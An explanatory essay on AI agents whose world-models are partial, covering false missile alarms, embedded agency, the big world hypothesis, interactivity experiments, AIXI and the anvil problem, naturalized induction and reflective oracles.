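# Agents with partial world-models whose actions affect the whole world

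## Partial models and actions in the whole world

In economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. To choose well, it has to predict the effects of its actions, and whatever it uses to predict them is its world-model. That might be a set of equations, a trained neural network or a taxi driver's knowledge of a city. In any realistic case, the model covers a small part of the agent's surroundings, but the agent's actions also affect the parts that the model omits. An agent can therefore reason correctly from its model and still be badly wrong about the effects of its actions.

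In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith introduced the problem with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals back. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the system's range as about 3,000 miles, a distance from which an echo returns in roughly three hundredths of a second. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the moon's echo came from 240,000 miles away and took 2.6 seconds. On the screens, it looked the same as the echo of a much nearer missile. The radar was working, but its designers had not allowed for a large object eighty times farther away than the missiles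 it was meant to detect.

It is hard to say how near the alarm came to disaster. Smith credits the common sense of an informal conference, whose members knew that the system was new and that Khrushchev was in New York. Wainstein and colleagues, who wrote for the Defense Department, report that the system predicted no points of impact and that both NORAD, the North American air-defence command, and the Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, notes that other accounts describe something close to panic, and says that the warning came with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent. That figure presumably rested on the assumption that the designers had thought of everything that could produce such an echo.

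### Why thought is partial and action is not

Smith began his argument with how people write programs. Before anyone can program a machine to administer a drug, someone has to describe the problem in terms of things like a patient, a drug, a rate of absorption, and a balance between benefit and toxicity. They might model the rate as proportional to the patient's weight or body surface, or as some function of weight, age and sex. The program then works only with those quantities. Traffic lights are a small-scale example of the consequences of relying on such a limited model. Many of them detect waiting vehicles by their metal, and bicycles often contain too little iron to trigger the change. Smith once saw a tractor still halfway across a junction when the cross-traffic got its green light, because the timing assumed a faster vehicle.

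Every model leaves out most of its subject. A hospital blueprint records how the beams connect, but it omits both finer details, such as the proteins in the wood, and higher-level facts, such as how well the operating room will serve its purpose. Smith thought such omissions were necessary for thinking, because anyone who tried to attend to everything would be overwhelmed by detail and never act. Models are, in his phrase, "inherently partial", and so are the thought and computation that rely on them.

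An agent's model may cover only part of the world, but the model doesn't determine which effects an action has. Someone who ploughs a field turns over the actual soil, with whatever happens to be in it. Similarly, "inject five milligrams" describes an event by two or three of its properties, but the event has many others, and the patient's body responds to them whether or not anybody wrote them down. Not every omitted effect is large. The nurse's hand also stirs the air in the room, which usually doesn't matter.

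Peter Ladkin (1996) argued in *Limiting Program Verification* that Smith had overstated the case by saying that every abstraction does some "violence" to its subject. A scale model of an aeroplane in a wind tunnel is a separate object, which resembles the real aeroplane in some ways and differs from it in others. But a count of five oranges in a bowl is exactly true of the bowl, even though it omits colour and taste. Euclidean geometry likewise describes a surface of one square metre exactly, if one calculates to three significant digits.

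Ladkin is right that an incomplete description can be true, and Smith partly concedes this. Smith says that all models fail to match the world in countless ways, and that the one at Thule failed in a way that happened to be crucial. But Ladkin's objection is stronger against Smith's view of description than against Smith's view of action. Someone who has correctly counted the oranges in a bowl still knows very little about what will happen when someone lifts it. Even Ladkin's best example, a proof that a chip does arithmetic correctly, depends on the assumption that the physical chip behaves as its specification requires.

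### Program, model and world

Smith drew three boxes in a row, with a program, description or thought on the left, the model in the middle, and the world on the right. He compared the model to a pair of glasses. Logicians have a precise account of how programs and descriptions correspond to models, called model theory, but Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of how models correspond to the world. He criticised program verification and simulation because both examine only the relationship between program and model. Researchers have since built parts of such a theory, mostly for worlds they can define mathematically.

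A program can work correctly according to its model and still fail in the world. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, recalls a demonstration of a robot that moved toy blocks. The robot picked up a block and dropped it because the block was not in its proper place, but the program went on executing "perfectly".

An agent can also discover from failures of this kind that its model is wrong. Suppose an industrial robot builds a three-dimensional representation of a wheel on a conveyor belt and reaches for the wheel. Its claw will close on the wheel only if the representation was accurate, and a camera or force sensor can register whether it did. According to Smith, an agent that learns this way needs senses good enough to detect the result, the ability to assess the information they provide, and the resources to revise its concepts, which is harder than adjusting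 a number. It must also be able to recover from its mistakes, which he called a luxury.

At Thule the people and the machinery together met these conditions. The officers had information from outside the radar, engineers identified the source of the echoes and changed how the system filtered them, and the error did little harm because nobody had retaliated. If the system had counter-attacked automatically, the last condition would have failed. The engineers could still have learned that the echoes came from the moon, but too late for it to be useful.

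Smith's second case concerns the data that a system takes in. He says an operator mounted a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack on a computer that happened to go into service when the main machine had a problem, and the simulation was briefly mistaken for a real attack. This happened at NORAD's headquarters on 9 November 1979. The Senate report on which Smith relied, Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), blamed only an "inadvertent introduction of simulated data". The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) rejects the story of the wrong tape. It says that software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers got into the live warning display in a way that nobody could later reproduce.

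A second source of evidence revealed that the alarm was false. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Brown wrote that the display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, while the radars and satellites were working normally and showed none. Officers began to notice the conflict within about a minute and concluded in less than six that the attack wasn't real. Ten fighters still took off in response to the false data, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board, according to the National Security Archive.

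### Terms and notation

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents that learn from reward, has the terms to state the mismatch exactly. The *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with, and its *state* is a full description of it at one moment. At each step the agent takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns an *observation* (what the agent's sensors register) and a *reward* (a number that scores what just happened). For a machine that administers a drug, the action is a dose, the observation is a blood reading, and the reward might be one point for every hour the patient spends in the safe range.

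A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action after each history or in each state. Its *value* is the total reward an agent can expect from following it. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on.

The standard formal environment is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for rewards and a table of transition probabilities. Each entry P(s' | s,a) is the probability that the next state is s' if the agent does a in state s. "Markov" means that someone who knows the present state and the action can predict the next state as well as if they knew the whole history. The state in an MDP is complete in this sense by definition.

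A real agent has no such guarantee. To show what its model lacks, let x stand for the variables that the model represents and u for everything that it omits, so that the full state is the pair (x,u). The world then moves by

P(x',u' | x,u,a)

while the agent predicts with a model of

P(x' | x,a).

Because u is missing from the conditions on the right of the bar, the agent cannot tell apart two situations that differ only in u. The best that it can do is to average over them:

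P(x' | x,a) = Σᵤ w(u | x) P(x' | x,u,a)

Here w(u | x) is the share of cases with a given x that also have a given u. Suppose, as an invented example, that the drug machine's model contains the patient's weight and the dose but not the state of the kidneys. A standard dose keeps 99 per cent of patients with healthy kidneys in the safe range, but only 40 per cent of those with damaged kidneys. If one in ten of the hospital's patients has damaged kidneys, a well-fitted model predicts a success rate of 93 per cent, which is correct for the hospital as a whole. On a ward where six patients in ten have damaged kidneys, the true rate is 64 per cent, but the model still predicts 93 per cent because nothing it represents has changed.

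The prediction also omits u'. If repeated doses damage the kidneys, the machine's own actions change u, but the model has no variable to represent the change. It will keep predicting 93 per cent for a patient who gets worse with every dose. Reward can also depend on u, in which case even a perfect forecast of x' leaves out part of an action's value.

### Alexei and Emmy

These definitions still place the agent outside its environment, sending in actions and receiving observations, a position no physical agent has. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI, uses two characters to show how much this assumes.

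Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind. If he doesn't know which game he is playing, he can hold every game it might be and rule out candidates as he plays. He isn't in the game, so he never has to think about himself and can be treated as having no parts. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" and include AIXI, a well-known mathematical ideal of a learning agent, among them.

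Emmy lives inside the environment that she is trying to affect. She has no function into which she can feed different actions, since the action that she takes is one more fact about the world she is in. A dualistic agent, larger than its world, can store an exact model and follow every course of action to its end, as MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* observes. Emmy can do neither in any straightforward way. Nor can she reason as Alexei does by striking out candidates, because she has no room for even one accurate and detailed candidate. (Theorists say that realizability fails for her.)

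Demski and Garrabrant list four features of embedded agents like Emmy:

- they have no well-defined input and output channels;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of parts similar to those of the environment.

The four are connected, they add. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's outputs come from.

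For an agent with a partial model, size and the missing channels matter most. Because the agent is smaller than its world, it has to leave something out of its model, so u is never empty. Size alone would be a fairly mild problem. If Alexei's memory were too small for his game, he would mispredict and lose, perhaps often, but his mistakes would affect only the game. A button press enters the game only as a button press, and nothing that happens there damages his eyes, his controller or his memory, so he can start again.

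Emmy has no such protection. The symbol a in her model labels a physical event, and that event can affect things she has no variable for, including the equipment she observes and thinks with. The warning systems had the same weakness. In 1979, the display at NORAD was supposed to show data from the sensors, but the computer that fed it could also send it test data. In 1960, according to Smith, an attempt to override the moon alarm failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. The other two features, self-improvement and being made of ordinary parts, matter when the agent's model omits the agent itself.

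## Why a model cannot hold the whole world

Emmy is part of her environment, so an exact model of it would have to include her, her memory, and the model in that memory. Such a model wouldn't fit in her memory. For example, a world of 100 on-off switches has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. If an agent's memory takes up 10 of those switches, it has only 2¹⁰ states, so each has to stand for 2⁹⁰ states of the world on average. Leaving itself out of the model wouldn't help the agent much, because the other 90 switches still have 2⁹⁰ possible states. With 50 switches, the agent could record everything outside itself, but it would have none left to think with, and the record would still omit the agent.

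The count assumes that the memory is finite. An infinite memory could hold a copy of a world that included it, much as there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. The count also assumes that the agent needs a separate record for every state the world could be in. If the agent only has to describe the world's actual state, and that state has a simple pattern, a few words may be enough. For example, "All the switches are on" completely describes one state of the 100 switches.

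### Short descriptions of large things

A description can contain itself. Take this instruction: Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys it ends up writing the whole instruction, including the quotation. A quine is a program that prints its own text in this way. Demski and Garrabrant use the technique to set up a miniature universe in which the agent's program and the universe's program each refer to the other's source code. So being inside something doesn't by itself prevent a model from containing a description of that thing. But a quine contains only its own fixed text, not a record of its memory, which changes at every step as the program runs.

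Physics supplies a stronger objection. The laws of nature may be short, and a short law fits easily into a small head. Demski and Garrabrant accept this. An agent smaller than its world could know the true physics and the initial conditions, they write, and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. It would be certain which universe it lived in and uncertain about most of what happens there. (They call this logical uncertainty, and a method called logical induction is one attempt to handle it.)

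Conway's Game of Life, devised in 1970, shows that simple rules can have consequences that are hard to work out. The game runs on an infinite grid of cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. Yet people have built patterns in the game that work as general-purpose computers. A method for predicting what eventually happens to every pattern could therefore also tell whether any given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such method exists. A pattern's state after a thousand steps can always be found by running all thousand, but there may be no quicker way.

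The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he also describes "pockets of reducibility", where shortcuts do exist, and suggests that concepts correspond to them. A well-known example is the glider in the Game of Life, a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Anyone with the concept of a glider can tell at once that after 4,000 steps it will be 1,000 cells further along the diagonal, as long as nothing hits it.

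An embedded agent also has to compute with parts of the world it is modelling. To forecast everything one step ahead, its computer would have to work through every change in the world, including its own, before those changes happened. The agent would also need to know the world's present state, which the law doesn't contain. If the world began simply, the agent could in principle use the law to simulate it from the beginning, but it would have to compute all of history and find itself in the result. (A forecast can also alter what it forecasts, a separate problem for which theorists have devised idealised machines called reflective oracles.) So a finite agent may well know the correct law of its world, but it can't also hold the world's state and everything that follows from it.

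### The big world hypothesis

A small agent may still do well despite these limits. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly without modelling the paper, the pencil or the rest of the world. Whether a partial model worsens an agent's performance depends on how much of the world matters to its task.

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, reinforcement-learning researchers at the University of Alberta, described what they called the big world hypothesis in a 2024 paper. Javed had already presented it at a seminar of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). According to Amii's summary, *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the hypothesis is that in many problems the agent is several orders of magnitude smaller than its world. Such an agent cannot represent the best policy or the value of each state, even with unlimited data, because it lacks the capacity to store what it would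 learn.

In an interview with Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton defends the hypothesis by saying it is obvious that the world is far more complex than any agent, since it contains many other agents. When he talks to investors, for example, what matters to him is what is going on in their minds, and he has no way to simulate that. This convinces me that an agent can't have an exact model of the world, but it doesn't settle how often the missing detail matters, which is still a hypothesis. Sutton and Javed have a stake in the answer because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning.

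How much limited memory changes good reasoning seems to depend on the size of the world relative to the agent. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020), a paper in theoretical economics, represents the decision maker as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. In a very small world, its best behaviour is close to that of an ideal Bayesian, who keeps a probability for every possibility and updates them all. In bigger worlds, its best behaviour departs further from that ideal.

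### An agent made of cells

Researchers who study big worlds usually limit the agent by hand, capping its storage, computation or energy use. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that these caps are ad hoc and get in the way of making agents larger, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning. They instead place the agent inside the environment, so that it is limited by being part of that environment.

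Lewandowski and colleagues describe a *universal-local environment*. It is universal because it can carry out any computation, including the one that constitutes an agent. It is local because every small piece of it changes by the same rule, which depends only on a finite neighbourhood. They use the Game of Life, which has both properties, as proof that such environments exist.

To predict one region of such an environment, one needs the region's own state and the state of some of its surroundings, called its *boundary-space*. For a single cell of the Game of Life and a single step, the boundary-space is the cell's eight neighbours, which makes nine cells including the cell itself. For two steps, the neighbours' neighbours matter too, and the total is 25. Influence travels at most one cell per step in any direction, so the cells that can affect the outcome after k steps form a square of (2k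 + 1)² cells. That is 441 cells for ten steps, 40,401 for a hundred, and just over four million for a thousand.

An agent with room for 10,000 cells could therefore predict one cell up to 49 steps ahead in the general case. To predict it 98 steps ahead, the agent would need 38,809 cells, nearly four times as many. Not all of those cells will matter in a given case, and in an empty region hardly any do, but the agent has to know that the region is empty. Predicting that a glider will travel 1,000 cells in 4,000 steps takes almost no computation, but the prediction is reliable only if nothing in an area of about 64 million cells interferes.

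The agent is an *embedded automaton*, a finite patch of the environment with inputs, outputs and an internal state. One rule determines the next internal state from the current input and internal state, which corresponds to learning. Another rule determines the output, which corresponds to a policy. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the agent's inputs make up its whole boundary-space over some number of steps, then the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which it sees only part of the state. They thus derive the usual picture of an agent with an input channel from a world where the agent is made of the same cells as everything else.

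The condition is strong, though, because it requires that the outside world affect the agent's internal state only through its inputs. Emmy has no such guarantee. A collision that scrambled the cells of her memory would break the condition, so the model represents her small size better than her exposure to damage.

An agent's capacity is limited because it has finitely many internal states. With unchanging input, a machine with eight internal states must return to one of them within eight steps, and from then on it repeats itself. For any given agent, some patterns of behaviour are therefore too long to produce, while the environment has no such bound. Much of this follows from assuming a finite agent in an infinite world, but the proof also shows that no increase in the agent's memory removes the limit. Lewandowski and colleagues also point out that an agent built from many cells can't read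 or write arbitrarily small details, and that the environment may take several steps for each one the agent takes.

### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues next ask what a limited agent should do with the capacity it has. Their measure, *interactivity*, uses algorithmic complexity: K(s), the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence s. An agent's behaviour is the sequence of its inputs and outputs, and its interactivity is

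K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

The second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour given its past. An agent that alternates left and right forever scores close to zero, because a very short program produces its behaviour even without the past. An agent that acts on fresh coin flips also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. The score is high when an agent's behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the best score an agent can reach, and that score grows with the agent's capacity.

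Lewandowski and colleagues argue that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting, and call this a "thesis" because it is speculative. But an agent can have high interactivity without doing anything useful. Suppose it records a thousand coin flips and then plays them back in order. Its behaviour takes about a thousand bits to describe from scratch but very few given the recording, so its interactivity is high, even though the playback may be useless. Lewandowski and colleagues also say that the aim of interactivity is not an accurate model of the world.

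No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, so the experiment used prediction error instead. It compared two copies of a predictor, one frozen and one that kept learning while the agent acted. Interactivity was the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's.

The agent in the experiment had no outside world. It observed only its own last action, which was a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network turned that list into the next action. At each step, the program simulated ten future actions, compared the two predictors on them, and adjusted the network slightly to widen the gap. The agent then took one action, and the real predictor learned from it. The predictor was always linear. The acting network was either a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add, or a deep nonlinear one with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Both kinds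 had at most four layers.

The nonlinear network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network sustained its interactivity by producing actions that resembled a constantly changing wave. A fixed linear predictor could predict any short stretch of the wave, but predicting all of it required a linear predictor that kept learning. Making the linear network wider raised its interactivity slightly. Making it deeper raised interactivity a lot but also made it fluctuate more.

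This is thin evidence that linear networks adapt better in general. Training had to pass through ten rolled-out steps of up to four layers each, an effective depth of up to 40, and Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability may explain part of the difference. The linear predictor may also have suited a linear network. The task is a useful test of learning algorithms because it needs no data or simulated environment, but it doesn't show how either network would perform in a world that the network did not create.

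### Tracking

Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent that seeks interactivity does worse if it stops learning. This is nearly true by definition, since interactivity measures the difference between a predictor's errors and those of its frozen copy, which is zero when the predictor stops learning. A different argument is needed to show that agents with ordinary goals should keep learning.

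In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton says that an agent should tune its approximation to the part of the world it is in, at the expense of the other parts. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this *tracking*. It can help even in a world whose rules never change, because a limited agent encounters the world one part at a time.

A robot has to predict the temperature but can store only one number. The temperature is always 20 degrees in the valley and 10 on the ridge, and the robot spends half its time in each place. The best fixed prediction is 15, which is always wrong by 5, a squared error of 25. The robot could instead track the temperature by moving its prediction halfway towards each new reading. When it climbs from the valley to the ridge, its prediction is then wrong by about 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. If it stays a hundred steps in each place, its average squared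 error is about 1.3. If it changes place at every step, the average is about 44, which is worse than the fixed prediction. The two methods do about equally well when each stay lasts five steps. A robot that could store both temperatures and tell where it was would not need to track.

The drug machine from earlier could also gain from tracking. On the ward where six patients in ten have damaged kidneys, a machine that kept updating its estimate would move it from 93 per cent towards the true 64 after a few dozen patients, although it has no variable for kidneys. But it would learn this from patients it had already dosed wrongly, and it would have to start again on the next ward. The tracking robot's error is also largest just after a move, when it is twice that of the fixed prediction. Tracking therefore suits an agent that can tolerate its first mistakes in a new place, which Smith called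 a luxury.

Sutton mainly objects that large language models' weights, the numbers set in training, never change in use. His interviewer answers that these systems keep memories of their users and learn from the text in front of them. Lewandowski and colleagues' definition of internal state can include anything the agent stores and updates, so a system with fixed weights and a changing memory does adapt to some extent. The interviewer also says that the newest self-driving car companies successfully train their systems mostly in simulation. Javed replies that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators whenever they failed to match the road, so on his account the engineers are the ones tracking the world.

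### The case for a compact model

Some researchers expect large models to need less of this correction over time. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on agents that must handle new tasks without practice, Jeen (2024) puts the big world hypothesis at one end of a scale and the *platonic representation hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues at the other. The platonic representation hypothesis is that deep networks will continue to converge on a shared statistical model of reality. If that model is compact enough to fit in a machine, the world may be less "big" for practical purposes than Javed and Sutton suppose. Jeen is more guarded about current methods, because simulators learned from existing data are always approximate and can be badly wrong outside their training conditions.

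The idea that capable agents acquire accurate models has some mathematical support. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an algorithm can recover an approximate world-model, with bounded error, from its policy alone. Some of these goals must take more than one step, because an agent can be perfect at every immediate goal and still have a policy that reveals nothing about the environment's transition probabilities. An agent that is good at many longer tasks must therefore have learned a good deal about how its environment works.

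But the theorem concerns the states of a formal environment, so the recovered model will lack whatever that environment omits. Convergence has a similar weakness as evidence, because models that agree can share the same gaps. If two hospitals have similar patients and neither records kidney function, drug machines trained on their records will both predict 93 per cent and both be wrong on the same ward.

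## Agents that leave themselves out of their model

An agent with unlimited memory could still have an incomplete model. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an ideal agent. It considers every environment a computer could simulate and plans by working out all the consequences exactly, but none of those environments contains AIXI itself.

### AIXI's formula

At step k, AIXI chooses its action aₖ by the following rule:

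aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The formula is easiest to read from the end. Each q is a program that might be the environment. U is a universal computer, which can run any program. Given q and a list of actions, U prints a list of observations o and rewards r. W counts only the programs that print exactly what AIXI has seen so far, followed by the future it is considering. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Ray Solomonoff introduced this way of favouring short programs in the 1960s, in a theory of prediction now called Solomonoff induction.

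The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until step m, the last step AIXI plans for. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action at that point. The arg max at the front gives the best action itself.

Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has seen. In both, pressing a red button gives a reward of 1. Pressing a blue button gives a reward of 0 in the first program, which is 3 bits long, and 3 in the second, which is 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 80 and 20 per cent of the total. With one press left, the expected reward is 1 for red and 0.6 for blue, so AIXI presses red. With ten presses left, the expected total is 10 for pressing red every time and 13.2 for pressing blue once and then staying with the better button, so AIXI presses blue to find out what it does.

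Nothing in this rule lets the environment alter AIXI. Actions are inputs to q, so q determines what follows an action but not which action AIXI takes. AIXI also treats its record of past actions, observations and rewards as exact, as if nothing could damage its memory. Each later max assumes that AIXI will still be there to choose the best action. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, sums this up as "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that AIXI plans its future decisions and so never has to predict them.

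AIXI can't be added to the list of programs either, because every program on the list is computable and AIXI is not. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) shows that a cut-down version has the same problem. Suppose a predictor considers only programs that run for at most t steps between observations. To simulate them all, it has to run for more than t steps itself, and so does any world that contains it. It therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence.

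### The anvil problem

AIXI pressed the blue button because AIXI might learn something useful. Suppose the untried action instead drops an anvil on the computer that runs AIXI. None of AIXI's hypotheses describes the anvil as destroying the thing that chooses AIXI's actions, so AIXI might drop the anvil to see what happens. Theorists call this the anvil problem.

AIXI would not necessarily do so. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the mathematics allows an interaction to end after a finite time. AIXI can therefore consider a program that prints nothing more once the anvil falls. As long as rewards are never negative, it has reason to avoid an action it expects to end the interaction. How strongly it expects this depends on its evidence, and every step it has survived rules out some programs that end early.

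AIXI cannot represent damage that changes its later choices while the game continues. Wyeth gives the example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward in such a room is 10 for good behaviour and −100 for misbehaviour, and that the radiation causes misbehaviour half the time. The average reward for a visit is then −45. AIXI will learn that misbehaving brings a low reward, but it plans to behave well next time, so it values the next visit at 10 and goes back in.

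Wyeth and Hutter have a fix for this, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At every step, the agent recalculates which actions it would have chosen in the past. If its body did something else, it attributes the difference to the environment. The robot can then learn that certain rooms change what it does. In *Anvil Problem*, Fox mentions the argument that a similar redefinition may solve the anvil problem in practice. The agent could infer that an anvil would have a similar but permanent effect, but only if it had first experienced harmless tampering with its hardware.

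Soares's own example uses a box of ten prizes instead of an anvil. An agent can take one prize, or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a very long computation, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The agent's thinking therefore affects the outcome without passing through its output channel. Wyeth isn't convinced by this case, because a practical approximation of AIXI that controlled its own computations would learn which of them made the prizes disappear. He prefers a version in which overheating makes the agent take actions it did not intend, as in the radioactive rooms.

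### Naturalized induction

Soares calls the general problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains and computes it *naturalized induction*. Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* treats Solomonoff induction as the standard example of the alternative, "Cartesian" induction, named after Descartes's separation of mind and body.

Solomonoff's problem is stated exactly. The possible worlds are all programs, a predictor scores well by giving high probability to each bit that the true program prints, and shorter programs get more weight. Soares finds no agreed equivalent of any of these three parts for an embedded agent. Most programs don't contain the agent, so the possible worlds should presumably be those that do, but nobody has satisfactorily defined what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. The set of possible worlds also has to include the real one, even if current physics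 turns out to be wrong. Scoring is difficult because an embedded agent can change what it has to predict. It could build a better sensor or sit in a dark room where nothing happens, and it isn't obvious whether either should improve its score. Favoring simple worlds also requires a way to measure the simplicity of whatever the possible worlds turn out to be.

One proposal, which Demski and Garrabrant credit to Bensinger, divides the agent's beliefs into what it knows by introspection, what it supposes about the physical universe, and a *bridging hypothesis* that connects the two. The cleaning robot might know by introspection that it is seeing red and has decided to turn left. Its physical theory would describe a building containing a machine with a camera and a chip. The bridging hypothesis would be that the robot sees red when certain pixels in the camera are active, and that its decisions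 are states of the chip. With this hypothesis, the robot could work out how radiation or an anvil would affect its decisions.

Demski and Garrabrant aren't sure that this is the right structure, and remark that nobody imagines babies learning this way. They also cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase "views from nowhere", because each physical hypothesis describes a world as if from outside. Only the bridge places the agent in it. Two identical robots in one building could therefore share a complete physical theory, and each would still need to find out which robot it was.

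### The road map

An agent that has located itself in its model faces another difficulty, because the model is now part of what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone trying to draw an accurate map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to disprove it, turning right if the map shows a left turn and vice versa. The mapmaker can't draw an accurate map, however much they know about roads or builders.

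Agents that predict each other can get into the same situation. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can win by predicting the opponent's move and playing the move that beats it, but if both players do this, their predictions can't both be right. If each player is a program that runs the other's program to find out what it will do, neither ever finishes.

Predicting oneself also makes it harder to choose. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If it is certain that it will take the $10, then taking the $5 has probability zero, and the expected value of taking it is 0/0, which is undefined. An agent that reasons by proof can do even worse. Suppose it takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more. A proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0" would make it take the $5. The statement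 would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make that statement true, one can prove the statement itself. An agent with enough time to search will therefore find the proof and take the $5.

### Reflective oracles

In rock-paper-scissors, if each player chooses every move with probability 1/3, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*. It specifies what the players should expect of each other, but not how they learn to expect it. To learn this, each must start by giving some probability to the other's true behaviour, which depends in turn on what the other believes. Game theorists call this starting condition a *grain of truth*.

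In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a general way to address this problem. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. Oracles usually form a hierarchy, where machines with a stronger oracle can answer questions about weaker machines but not about machines of their own type. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about machines that consult that same oracle. The questions take the form "Is the probability that this machine prints 1 greater than p?"

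A machine can ask an oracle whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes would make the probability 0, and always answering no would make it 1, so either answer would be false. A reflective oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability. The machine then prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the rules allow the oracle to give either answer at that value.

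The mapmaker could do the same by tossing a coin to decide which turn to draw. The builders would still go the other way, but a forecast of "left or right, with equal probability" would be accurate. Randomising removes the contradiction because the mapmaker no longer predicts which way the road will turn, so the forecast would be useless to anyone who wanted to know that.

Reflective oracles allow agents to learn about one another. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), built a set of environments large enough to include other agents of the same kind. They proved that these agents get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium if they all use *Thompson sampling*, which means picking a hypothesis at random, weighted by its probability, and acting as if it were true.

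According to Demski and Garrabrant, agents with reflective oracles need unlimited processing power, as AIXI does, and so know every consequence of their beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful, because Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate one reflective oracle. The program's answers eventually settle, so one can stop it at any time and use the latest answer, but without knowing how good that answer is. No one has proved the same for AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter still call the ideal agent's unlimited computation a serious limitation, and say it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

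### Joint AIXI

One simpler way to try to include AIXI in its own model is to have it predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent *joint AIXI*. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only its *percepts*, each of which is an observation and a reward. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but according to Wyeth and Hutter nobody had analysed it in detail.

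The change makes joint AIXI treat its own actions as evidence. Suppose it has two hypotheses, one that it is a cautious robot in a dangerous building and one that it is a careless robot in a safe building. If it moves cautiously, it gives the first hypothesis more weight and expects more danger, although it has seen nothing new. Ordinary AIXI updates its beliefs only in response to percepts. Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe joint AIXI as following a form of *evidential decision theory*, in which an agent values an action partly for what it indicates about the world.

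Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a very simple environment. The action is 0 or 1, there is nothing to observe, and the reward is a copy of the action. Using a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, they prove that for some sequences of actions joint AIXI never reliably learns this pattern, which a person would see within a few turns. On infinitely many turns, the probability it assigns to the correct reward is below 1 by at least some fixed amount.

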